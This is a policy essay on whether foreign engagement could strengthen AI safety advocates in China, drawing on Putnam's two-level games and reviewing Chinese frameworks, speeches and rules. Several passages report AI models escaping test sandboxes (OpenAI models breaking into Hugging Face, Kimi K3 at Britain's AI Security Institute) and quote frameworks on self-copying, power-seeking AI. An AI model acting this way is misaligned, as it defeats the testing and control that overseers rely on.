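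The Chinese authorities have drawn the same distinction. On 14 September 2026, a standards body working under the CAC's guidance published a framework calling for vigilance about recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that on the same day China Daily, a state newspaper, attacked the American call for a slowdown as a ploy to preserve US dominance. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

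The proposed slowdown was also peculiar from a Chinese point of view, because in September Amodei had combined his call for it with a demand for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, to keep the American lead. A Chinese scientist could reject that proposal for patriotic or commercial reasons and still accept limits that applied equally to both countries. In the published accounts of the forum, nobody seems to have asked Gao or Gong about equal limits, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they would accept them.

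Xue's warning still poses a problem for Gao's proposal to restrict only the systems that could rewrite their own goals. Regulators would have to recognise those systems in time, and Xue doubts that even the developers can. If he is right, a government can either watch models closely and accept that it will sometimes notice too late, or stop some of them earlier than the evidence requires. Gong's incident reports would help a government that chose to watch, because regulators would learn from each failure what to look for in the next model. The reports would not help with a first failure that nobody could reverse.

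## How could engagement from abroad strengthen safety advocates inside China?

Xue Lan and Gao Wen can debate in Hong Kong when to restrict a model, but neither of them can make the rule. The empowerment argument holds that people outside China can affect who wins such a dispute once it reaches the government. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Some Chinese experts want measures against catastrophic AI risk that parts of the government resist or neglect.
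2. China's leaders have not settled the matter, so a shift in influence between the two sides could change policy.
3. An expert's influence depends partly on things that foreigners can supply, such as recognition, technical knowledge or a promise to accept the same rule.
4. Engagement supplies these things to safety advocates more than to their rivals.
5. They help the advocates more than the suspicion that comes with foreign contact hurts them.

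The conclusion is that engagement makes China's policy on catastrophic risk stronger than it would otherwise be. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. When China is invited to a summit, Beijing chooses who attends, and an official who cares mainly about growth can also gain new contacts and a better reputation by going.

Most publications that make this argument make only part of it. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a Carnegie commentary, Singer (2024) urged David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, to discuss AI risk on his visit to China. Singer argued mainly that the two countries' interests had aligned, since neither wants a terrorist to build a bioweapon with an AI system's help. He also observed that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since the Bletchley summit. This timing doesn't show that the summit caused the concern, because the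 models were also improving quickly and might have worried Chinese scientists anyway.

Singer and colleagues came closer in their history of CnAISDA, which makes a causal claim about influence inside China. They wrote that including senior Chinese figures at Bletchley, and in the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below growth. Sheehan (2026) is more cautious in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks contact can make both countries better at safety work, but he expects the most important decisions to come from inside each country. None of the three works defends all five premises.

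The simpler case for including China, which Rishi Sunak and Horsfall made at the time of Bletchley, doesn't depend on strengthening safety advocates. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the American version, which is that the safety of Chinese systems matters to the United States because AI risks cross borders. This reasoning would hold even if all officials in Beijing agreed with each other. The two arguments can also lead to different policies. If the aim is to reduce shared risks, foreigners should talk to whoever can make commitments for China, and an agreement that Beijing keeps is a success even if the advocates gain nothing from it. If the aim is to empower the advocates, a scientists' meeting can be worth holding even if it commits nobody.

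### Bargaining at two tables

Foreign pressure can help one side of a domestic dispute. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) begins with the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to lift its controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the German stimulus but acted reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed". An official in Japan's finance ministry, which had opposed the Japanese stimulus, attributed the result 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics.

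Putnam turned this into the model of a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and, at home, with ministries, parties and interest groups. The "win-set" is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home if people could only accept or reject them. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. The model doesn't require a democracy. One of Putnam's examples is the Japanese military's role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A leader in China would likewise need the support of a ministry that could quietly fail to carry out an agreement.

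A foreign government can enlarge the win-set without changing anyone's mind, by making possible something that nobody at home could deliver. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. A foreign government can also offer a benefit to an undecided group, and Putnam would judge that benefit by the support it wins, not by its value to the whole country. Sometimes a message from abroad does change minds, which he calls reverberation. One German who was late to support the stimulus explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had eventually supported it.

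Bonn is an encouraging precedent, but Putnam expected persuasion from abroad to work better between countries with close relations, and better on economic questions than on military ones. He also described disputes, such as the Soviet-American arms talks, in which everyone at home wants the other side to give up more and people differ only over how much risk of deadlock to accept. AI safety could resemble Bonn or the arms talks. Foreigners have someone to help, as they did in Bonn, if some Chinese officials want dangerous models tested for China's own sake, but not if all of them regard testing as a concession to America.

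### Experts who tell governments what to want

Putnam mostly assumes that each group knows what it wants, but Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert advice, considers officials who don't. When officials can't assess a technical problem, such as a threat to the ozone layer, they turn to specialists, whose explanation of its causes partly defines the country's interest. Haas uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a practical aim. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments' policies are more likely to converge. The network gains lasting influence when its members gain power inside ministries and international secretariats. Officials often don't ask for the experts' help until there is a crisis.

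Haas also gives reasons for doubt. Earlier studies had found that scientists had, at best, a slight and temporary influence on American policy. When experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question. Some contributors to the journal issue assumed that leaders take technical advice only when it serves goals they already have. If they are right, Xi could listen to Andrew Yao for years and use only the advice that suited him.

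The Chinese and Western scientists who sign the IDAIS statements fit Haas's definition fairly well. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about open-source models, fit it less well as a pair. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticised most research on these networks for focusing narrowly on scientists. The criticism applies here too, since a former diplomat or law professor may know better than a computer scientist how to get a text through the State Council.

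### A testing rule and a ministry that objects

Suppose Chinese safety advocates propose a new rule. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to test whether the model could help someone create a pathogen or could evade its operators' control, and send the results to a regulator. The CAC's registration system already provides part of what the rule would need, and Sheehan judges that China's AI rules have not dramatically slowed innovation.

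An economic ministry opposes the proposal. Its officials argue that American firms face no such rule, so it would delay every Chinese release and only help America. Foreigners could help the advocates answer this objection in five ways.

### Recognition and a counterpart body

The simplest channel is recognition. If a foreign government or scientific body treats a Chinese expert as an authority, officials in Beijing may notice, and a ministry that needs advice on AI risk may consult that expert. This works only if Chinese leaders care about foreign opinion of Chinese science and the expert already has some access, since a foreign panel can't appoint anyone to a Chinese drafting committee. The most famous advocates probably gain least. Yao, for example, won his Turing Award long before Bletchley. A little-known specialist in testing could gain a good deal from a seat on an international panel.

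Recognition from abroad might get an advocate of the testing rule invited to the meeting where officials discuss it, but the advocate would still have to answer the ministry's objection. Experts can also use their standing for other purposes, as Fu Ying did when she defended open-source models in Paris.

Engagement can also strengthen safety advocates when foreign institutions need a Chinese counterpart. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues report that in June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent such an institute. CnAISDA brought existing organisations together, so the government did not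 have to choose one over the others.

Experts who run a counterpart body have a continuing reason to brief officials and ask ministries for information. By Haas's account, though, their influence should last only if the body has work to do at home, with staff, money and a part in drafting or testing. In mid-2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. A counterpart body can also bring in the advocates' rivals. CnAISDA's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese, and one of its members is a centre for industrial development under MIIT. Singer and colleagues thought the centre might be there to balance the safety side.

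If the body employed testers, it could tell the economic ministry how long the proposed tests take and what they have found. A body that handled only foreign relations could report that foreigners approve of testing, but that is unlikely to impress officials worried about foreign competition.

### Designs that officials can copy

Officials who accept that a risk is real may still not know what to require of developers. Foreign experts can supply test methods, thresholds and draft rules. After developers at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks, an industry alliance guided by MIIT drew up a Chinese version of the commitments. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance could adapt an existing text, and Chinese firms did not have to sign a foreign one.

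Sheehan thinks the two countries should share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, because frontier safety research is newer in China. He admits that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable is probably worth sharing, even with an adversary.

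Much of this knowledge spreads without any meeting. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analysed 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Of the 61, 85 per cent took no position on the essays, and only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Such cuts may make the warnings easier to use in Beijing by removing what would offend officials. The article relies on Sheehan's research to argue that academics, journalists and company researchers carry foreign debates into the drafting of regulations. Its own counts show that these ideas have a large audience, but not that they influence regulators.

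Engagement therefore has to add something that Chinese experts can't get by reading. That is probably practical experience, such as how testers draw a hidden ability out of a model or how often a test misses one. This would help only if foreigners were willing to share that experience and Chinese engineers had somewhere to apply it. For the testing rule, using methods that have already been tried could cut the expected delay from months to weeks. That would weaken the ministry's objection, but it would still be true because American firms would face no delay.

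### An offer to accept the same rule

A reciprocal offer from America could win over Chinese officials who object to rules that bind only China. Suppose officials with 35 per cent of the influence over the decision want compulsory testing whatever America does, officials with another 20 per cent want it only if American firms must test too, and the rest oppose it in any case. A rule for China alone would have 35 per cent support and fail. If Washington offered to bind American developers as well, support would rise to 55 per cent and the rule would pass, even though no official's preferences had changed.

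More generally, let *a* be the share that supports the rule unconditionally and *c* the share that supports it only if the other country accepts it too. The offer decides the outcome when *a* is at most one half but *a* + *c* is more than one half. If *c* is too small, the offer fails, and if *a* is above one half, the advocates don't need it.

Nobody in Beijing counts votes this way, and Xi's opinion can outweigh several ministries. Schmidt may therefore be a better comparison than a divided committee. If Xi already leaned towards testing, an American offer would let him adopt it without appearing to give America an advantage.

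The offer must be credible, but an American president can make it in good faith and still fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused to ratify the change. Congress could likewise block a promise to make testing compulsory. The ministry's stated objection must also be its real one. If its officials want faster growth, they will find another objection once America agrees to test, though the advocates will at least have learned that the stated objection was not the real one.

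Sheehan rejects a different bargain, in which China does more on safety and the United States relaxes its chip controls. He argues that a government can't make real progress on AI safety if it treats the work as a half-hearted concession. More chips might well win over a ministry focused on economic growth, but that ministry could then have to help enforce a rule it never wanted. He also thinks binding reciprocal commitments are unlikely for now, and recommends that each side learn more about the other's safety practices. Advocates could then at least show the ministry which tests American developers already run, even without a law requiring them.

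### A commitment that officials can quote

The fifth channel is a public commitment by a leader. In the winter of 1978–79, President Jimmy Carter's administration argued over whether to lift controls on oil prices. Both sides agreed that his pledge at the Bonn summit was central to the debate and helped bring about the final decision. Participants also quoted summit texts at home to justify their policies. One of Schmidt's aides privately called such an argument "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

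Chinese officials use their leaders' texts similarly. In July 2024, a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, set the goal of an AI safety supervision system but didn't specify which risks it should cover. A senior official in Jiangsu province then discussed this goal in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology", according to Singer and colleagues. The official used the leadership's vague goal to argue for something more specific.

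A promise to a foreign leader could serve the same purpose if it appears in an official Chinese record and is specific enough to rule something out. Xi's statement to Trump that AI "must be kept under human control" meets the first condition. An advocate could cite it and ask how the ministry would know a model stays under control if nobody tests it, but the ministry could reply with one of Xi's many statements in favour of development. Scott Bessent's account of an agreement on military AI is of little use to a Chinese officer unless Beijing publishes its own version.

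### What an observer would see

Most of these effects would occur in private meetings, so an observer has to look for public signs of them and separate those from signs that would have appeared anyway.

| Channel | Evidence that it worked | Similar event that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign recognition | A ministry asks an expert to help draft a rule after an appointment abroad, having ignored the same advice before | The expert receives more invitations abroad |
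| Counterpart body | It gains staff, a budget and a formal role in testing Chinese models | It sends delegates to summits |
| Technical knowledge | A Chinese standard adopts a foreign test for a risk that earlier rules did not cover | A Chinese text uses the same general terms as a foreign one |
| Reciprocal offer | A ministry drops its objection after the offer, or a draft rule takes effect only when the American one does | China announces a rule that it had already planned |
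| Leadership commitment | A regulation cites the leader's words to justify a new duty for developers | Officials repeat the words in speeches |

### The same reasoning in Washington

American opponents of regulation have their own version of the ministry's objection, "but China will not stop". A Chinese testing rule would help American safety advocates answer it. They can already draw on China's existing rules to some extent, since Sheehan argues that the United States can learn from the regulatory machinery without copying Chinese censorship. AI Frontiers reports that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders put two senior Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, on a panel about existential risk from AI, where Americans who believe that nobody in China worries about the subject could hear them discuss it.

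While preparing for the Bonn summit, some American officials sought this kind of help by inviting their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder to reduce its oil imports. A sceptical senator could still argue, as Liz Truss did before Bletchley, that Beijing won't keep its word. Published test results from Chinese developers would be harder to dismiss than another Chinese signature on a declaration.

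If opinion in both governments is divided 35, 20 and 45, as in the example, each would adopt the rule only if the other did too. Advocates in each country therefore need the other government to act, but neither government wants to go first. A joint announcement could solve this if both sides believed it. After Bonn, West Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices.

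### When contact hurts the advocates

An advocate's rivals can use foreign contact as evidence of disloyalty. Supporters of the testing rule are especially vulnerable because the ministry already argues that the rule would help America. If an American foundation has paid for their research, or an American official praises them by name, the ministry can question their loyalty instead of arguing about costs. The charge would be more convincing if Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week or called for testing as a way to preserve its lead. Foreigners can also do harm by saying in public that engagement strengthens the advocates, because Beijing will see that they hope to shift the balance inside its government. In Bonn, by contrast, only Schmidt's closest advisers knew that he wanted other governments to push him.

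Publicity can also reduce the number of acceptable agreements. Putnam observed that politicising an issue often draws in groups that have little to lose if the talks fail. A quiet technical discussion about testing might involve a few regulators and laboratories. If it turned into a public argument about giving in to America, the armed forces and nationalist commentators might join in.

Foreigners may also misjudge whom to help. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, even though they came from allied countries with a free press. Outsiders know far less about Chinese ministries. The Economist and Channing Lee disagree about which side of the debate MIIT is on, so a foreign government trying to reward the most safety-minded ministry could easily choose the wrong one.

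These dangers are smaller when advocates can present a measure as China's own. Singer and colleagues expect safety ideas to spread when they complement a country's interests and its institutions can adapt them. Advocates could present the testing rule as an extension of the registration system and cite foreign methods as technical references.

A broken promise would be harder to recover from. Suppose the advocates persuade the ministry to accept testing because an American rule is coming, and Congress then rejects that rule. Chinese firms would bear the burden the ministry predicted, and its officials would remember that the advocates had told them not to worry.

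## What do Beijing's policies and statements show about its priorities?

The empowerment argument only works if China's leaders are still open to persuasion. If they consider catastrophic AI risk unimportant, or a foreign pretext for holding China back, recognition from abroad won't make any minister listen to Xue Lan. Critics of engagement think the leaders do hold such views, and cite China's existing AI rules as evidence. They argue that these rules serve political control and economic growth, and that foreigners who see concern about dangerous AI in them are naive.

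Beijing's published texts are reasonable evidence of its leaders' priorities, because the leaders run a very large bureaucracy partly through these texts, and provincial officials need to understand from them what their superiors want. The texts are weaker evidence of what the leaders privately believe, which outsiders can't check.

### The case that "safety" means control

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Air Street Press, which belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published an essay against inviting China. Its first reason was that Chinese regulation was "motivated less by a sincere commitment to safety and more by political control". It cited China's 2022 regulation on deepfakes and similar media, which refers repeatedly to "correct political direction", and the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbid anything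 that might subvert state power. It also quoted Matt Sheehan, who had written that the first goal of Chinese AI rules was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, particularly in controlling information.

The same essay argued that the Party might be unable to manage a serious risk even if it wanted to. It cited research from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on "disaster amnesia", the habit of burying bad news and learning little from accidents. Officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for four months, and for years they suppressed reports of HIV-contaminated blood transfusions. This objection is separate and in some ways more worrying, because even leaders who sincerely feared loss of control could learn of the first incident too late if a company or city government hid it.

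Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and by July 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China cared about the same safety risks as Americans did. Alex Colville of the China Media Project responded by comparing the commitments with a standard that the CAC, China's internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standard requires chatbot developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating core socialist values. Sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write treat the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard, so Colville concluded that they probably understood "safety" in the commitments the same way.

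He also tested three approved models. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored alternatives. Zhipu often sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

Colville shows that political censorship is a large part of what Chinese regulators call AI safety, and that they enforce it. He doesn't show that censorship is their only concern, nor does he claim to, since he thinks scientists are right to seek talks about catastrophic risks. A company can employ censors and also test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. The charge that the empowerment argument is naive would hold only if the other Chinese texts contained little about catastrophic risk, or if it appeared in them only for show.

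### What the texts ask for, and of whom

| Date | Text | What it asks, and of whom | Force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The government should set up a system for supervising AI safety | None |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Developers and users should guard against a list of risks that includes loss of control | Guidance |
| March 2025 | Standard for generative AI services | Developers must test for 31 risks, with political ones first | Binding in practice, because models need the CAC's approval |
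| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | Officials should write laws and build monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan | Ministries and local governments should spread AI through the economy | None; adoption targets for officials |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | As in 2024, with prevention of loss of control as a principle | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | A duty in general terms |
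| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference | Countries should build the same systems and keep AI under human control | None |
| September 2026 | Framework update | Developers and regulators should watch for progress beyond human expectations and control | Guidance |

The Third Plenum's decision has one clause on AI safety. The drafters put it in a passage on public safety, near biosecurity and disaster response, and covered the management of generative AI separately, in a passage about the internet and public opinion. This separation suggests that they meant more than censorship by "AI safety".

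When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he talked mostly about self-reliance, which for China means making its own advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. By August the government had turned the growth side of his message into a plan with numerical targets. Besides its 70 per cent target for 2027, the "AI+" initiative aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 90 per cent penetration by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The plan's short passage on safety mentions opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, which worry a government that wants people to trust AI products enough to use them.

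No Chinese text sets a comparable numerical target for safety. A governor's superiors will notice if he misses a 70 per cent target, but it is much harder to show that he has failed to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials who have time for only one of the two instructions will probably choose the numerical target.

Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, thinks China's leadership has so far preferred practical adoption of AI to the American pursuit of superintelligence. She wrote this in her introduction to an essay in *China's AI Strategy* by Di, a Chinese scholar who urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to fear it, but it also gives up less by accepting limits on it.

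### How the safety framework changed

The frameworks contain the clearest official language on catastrophic risk. According to CNA, the 2024 version said it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle of preventing loss of control was about threats to human survival. According to Mint, the September 2026 update warned that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale, and called for monitoring whether AI progress might outrun people's ability to control it.

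The frameworks' wording has become more specific with each version, under the same regulator that asks chatbots about socialist values. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that political control has displaced every other concern. The expert commentary published in Chinese on a regulator's website suggests that the frameworks are meant for a domestic audience, though they may be partly for foreign readers too.

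Xi's own statements are vaguer, and his subordinates add different specifics. On 17 July 2026 he told the Shanghai conference that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. Two days later the website of *Qiushi* (求是网), the Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary on the phrase, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It gave biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data as examples of unsteadiness, and argued that AI needs both qualities because steadiness alone is stagnation and speed alone is reckless.

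On 24 July the same website ran a very different article about risk, signed Zhong Yan, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (“Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?”, 2026), Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, and wrote that more and more people regard the risk as real.

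He called for faster governance, which he said was "by no means" a refusal to develop AI. He criticized the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety. He wanted the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and add guardrails to their models. Most of his demands were aimed at Americans because the incident was American. He also asked all countries to oppose overly broad uses of "national security", a standard Chinese complaint about export controls.

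The two articles came out within a week of each other on the same Party website, and both cited the same speech by Xi. A safety advocate and someone who thinks the main danger is a biased hiring algorithm can therefore both quote Xi on human control without departing from the official line.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine that the CAC manages. It was one of the most detailed accounts of AI danger by a senior Chinese official. Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, and the financial site Jinrongjie (金融界), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reproduced long passages. Chen gave his risks in this order:

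1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the political system and its ideology. More than 500 million people in China use AI products, he noted.
2. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive data to foreign chatbots.
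4. Unnamed countries use export controls, technical standards and closed software to keep others behind.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions unsettle society faster than laws can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare. His example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The six don't include loss of control, and the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that the essay doesn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*). Bloomberg's reporters judged that Chen saw AI danger mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*.

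The fourth item shows how broadly *anquan* can be used. Chen counted America's refusal to sell China its best chips as an AI risk, so he wanted more chip research and more data centres. He also wanted a monitoring platform, early warning and regular safety guidance, which a safety advocate could support.

The critics can fairly treat the essay as their best recent evidence. But Chen runs an intelligence service, and an intelligence chief anywhere would put foreign enemies first. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, an official at the CAC, gave a different list of five risks, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The first was the technology's inherent weaknesses. The second was leaps in capability that were overturning older approaches to safety, with "extreme loss-of-control risks" now appearing. Misuse was fourth, and "technological hegemony",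 with no country named, was last. CNA reported that she also called for special vigilance about frontier models that break out of a sandbox (a closed testing environment) and attack real systems outside it.

Wang ranks far below Chen, but the comparison is still evidence against Beijing having a single ordering of AI risks, because the two lists appeared within two weeks of each other and the CAC was behind the publication of both.

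### The answer to the slowdown proposals

Dario Amodei published his first essay calling for slower frontier development on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, supported him. The Global Times, a nationalist Chinese state newspaper, responded within two days, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" directed at China. On Monday China Daily compared the three men's companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing who may join, and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

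The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Mint's account shows that he was answering a question about both the calls for a slowdown and the fear that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. A Chinese spokesman would have called that fear of China fearmongering whatever his government thought about rogue AI. Many headlines nevertheless treated his answer as a rejection of AI safety worries in general.

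Other details suggest that the quarrel was over the terms. Only a few days before it attacked Amodei's proposal, the Global Times relayed warnings by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated into English in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Its editorial argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, which assumes that the risk exists. Chen's essay, published the same day as the editorial, did not mention the American calls.

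Amodei had proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, together with tighter curbs on Chinese developers. Chinese newspapers objected to the part that would have held China back and given it no say in the rules. A unilateral slowdown by American laboratories, by contrast, would have let Chinese ones catch up, so a government that cared only about winning should have welcomed it.

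Still, none of the replies that Reuters and Bloomberg reported contained a counter-offer, such as accepting a speed limit if it applied equally to both countries. Guo called instead for "open and inclusive development". A counter-offer would have carried little risk, because Trump had already rejected a slowdown and would almost certainly have refused, and it would have made China look responsible and America reckless. Chinese officials may dislike the idea of slowing down, as the scientists at the Hong Kong forum did in December, or they may not have wanted to commit themselves on a subject that Xi was about to discuss in Washington. The September replies show that Beijing rejects restraint on American terms. It might still accept limits that bind both countries equally, though the lack of a counter-offer is a mildly discouraging sign.

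### *Qiushi* on human survival

Two months later, in mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* itself printed the strongest warning so far, in an article on an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). This is the idea that self-improving AI could advance faster and faster until humans can't keep up. The article warned that in such an explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese discussion, notes that some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading the term could describe rapid progress in general, but the article would still warn of a threat to human survival.

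Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His opinion carries some weight because he was not easily persuaded. In 2023, Air Street Press had cited him to show that Chinese regulation was about controlling information.

The more cautious reading is that the article gives the journal's own view and doesn't announce a change of policy. It contains no call to slow down. Officials study *Qiushi*, but it prints theoretical discussion as well as instructions, and its most authoritative items are Xi's own speeches. Party publications also contradict one another. In June, a sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscript*, printed Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which describes AI as a tool of production, not a mysterious "digital life", and treats panic about machines replacing humans as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement.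 Anyone who took Yang's article as the Party's position would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the one suggested by the *Qiushi* article, which raised the issue of human survival five months later.

If the November article did signal new policy, other official texts should begin to repeat its language. An early example gives little sign of this. On 1 December the People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an article on safe and controllable AI by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang quotes Xi's July speech and lists systems out of control among the dangers, along with hallucinations, data abuse and deepfakes, but doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. He does call for audit trails, close monitoring and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and for a list of red lines. Zhang may have written most of it before the *Qiushi*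 article appeared, and Beijing would not choose a provincial academic to announce a new line. Xi's speeches and rules for developers during 2027 will be better evidence.

The warning also had precedents. In January the People's Daily published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a leading safety advocate, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng (彭, 曾; 2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）*). Alongside that conversation, Zhong's July article and the frameworks, the *Qiushi* text looks like the high point of a gradual trend, which fits Sheehan's reading and the cautious one about equally well. The language has become stronger, but it has not yet led to a decision.

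### Words and duties

Together, these texts require Chinese developers to do little about catastrophic risk. The frameworks are guidance, and speeches and Party articles bind officials loosely and companies not at all. By contrast, a chatbot must pass the political tests in the March 2025 standard before it can go on sale. Measured by what a company can lose a product over, the critics are right that Beijing is far more concerned about forbidden opinions than about loss of control.

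China still has no national AI law, which would be the obvious place for a firmer duty. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI into national law for the first time. It commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to improve risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no rules on which models developers may release.

The May 2026 policy on agents goes furthest. Under it, developers should improve their control over agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. But developers could present many small changes as improvements, and regulators would struggle to prove them wrong. China has therefore begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard requires developers to show before release that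 an agent can't escape its sandbox, regulators will have turned a warning into a legal requirement. If it mostly requires agents to protect user data and keep records, the critics' case will be stronger.

Chinese laboratories keep working towards the abilities that *Qiushi* described. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters. Wang Lihong warned about such escapes at a press conference a few weeks later, but her warning doesn't stop companies from releasing new models.

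Beijing's statements still have some value as evidence, because Chinese regulation often begins with vague texts from the central authorities, which ministries and standards bodies then turn into detailed rules. The standard on chatbots, for example, was in preparation for more than a year before its release. A gap between the warnings of 2024 and 2025 and binding rules in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether or not Beijing is serious. The longer the gap lasts, the stronger the evidence that it isn't.

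### Putting growth first and still accepting a limit

Even if every document puts growth first, the argument from priorities has a further weakness, because a ranking of goals doesn't show how much of one goal a government would give up for another. Suppose a testing rule costs 0.1 per cent of China's national output each year, and an AI disaster would destroy 20 per cent of it. An official who cares only about output should support the rule if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point, since 0.5 per cent of 20 per cent is 0.1 per cent. An official who thinks the rule lowers the chance by a full point would therefore support it, while a colleague with the same priority who expects a reduction of a tenth of a point would oppose it.

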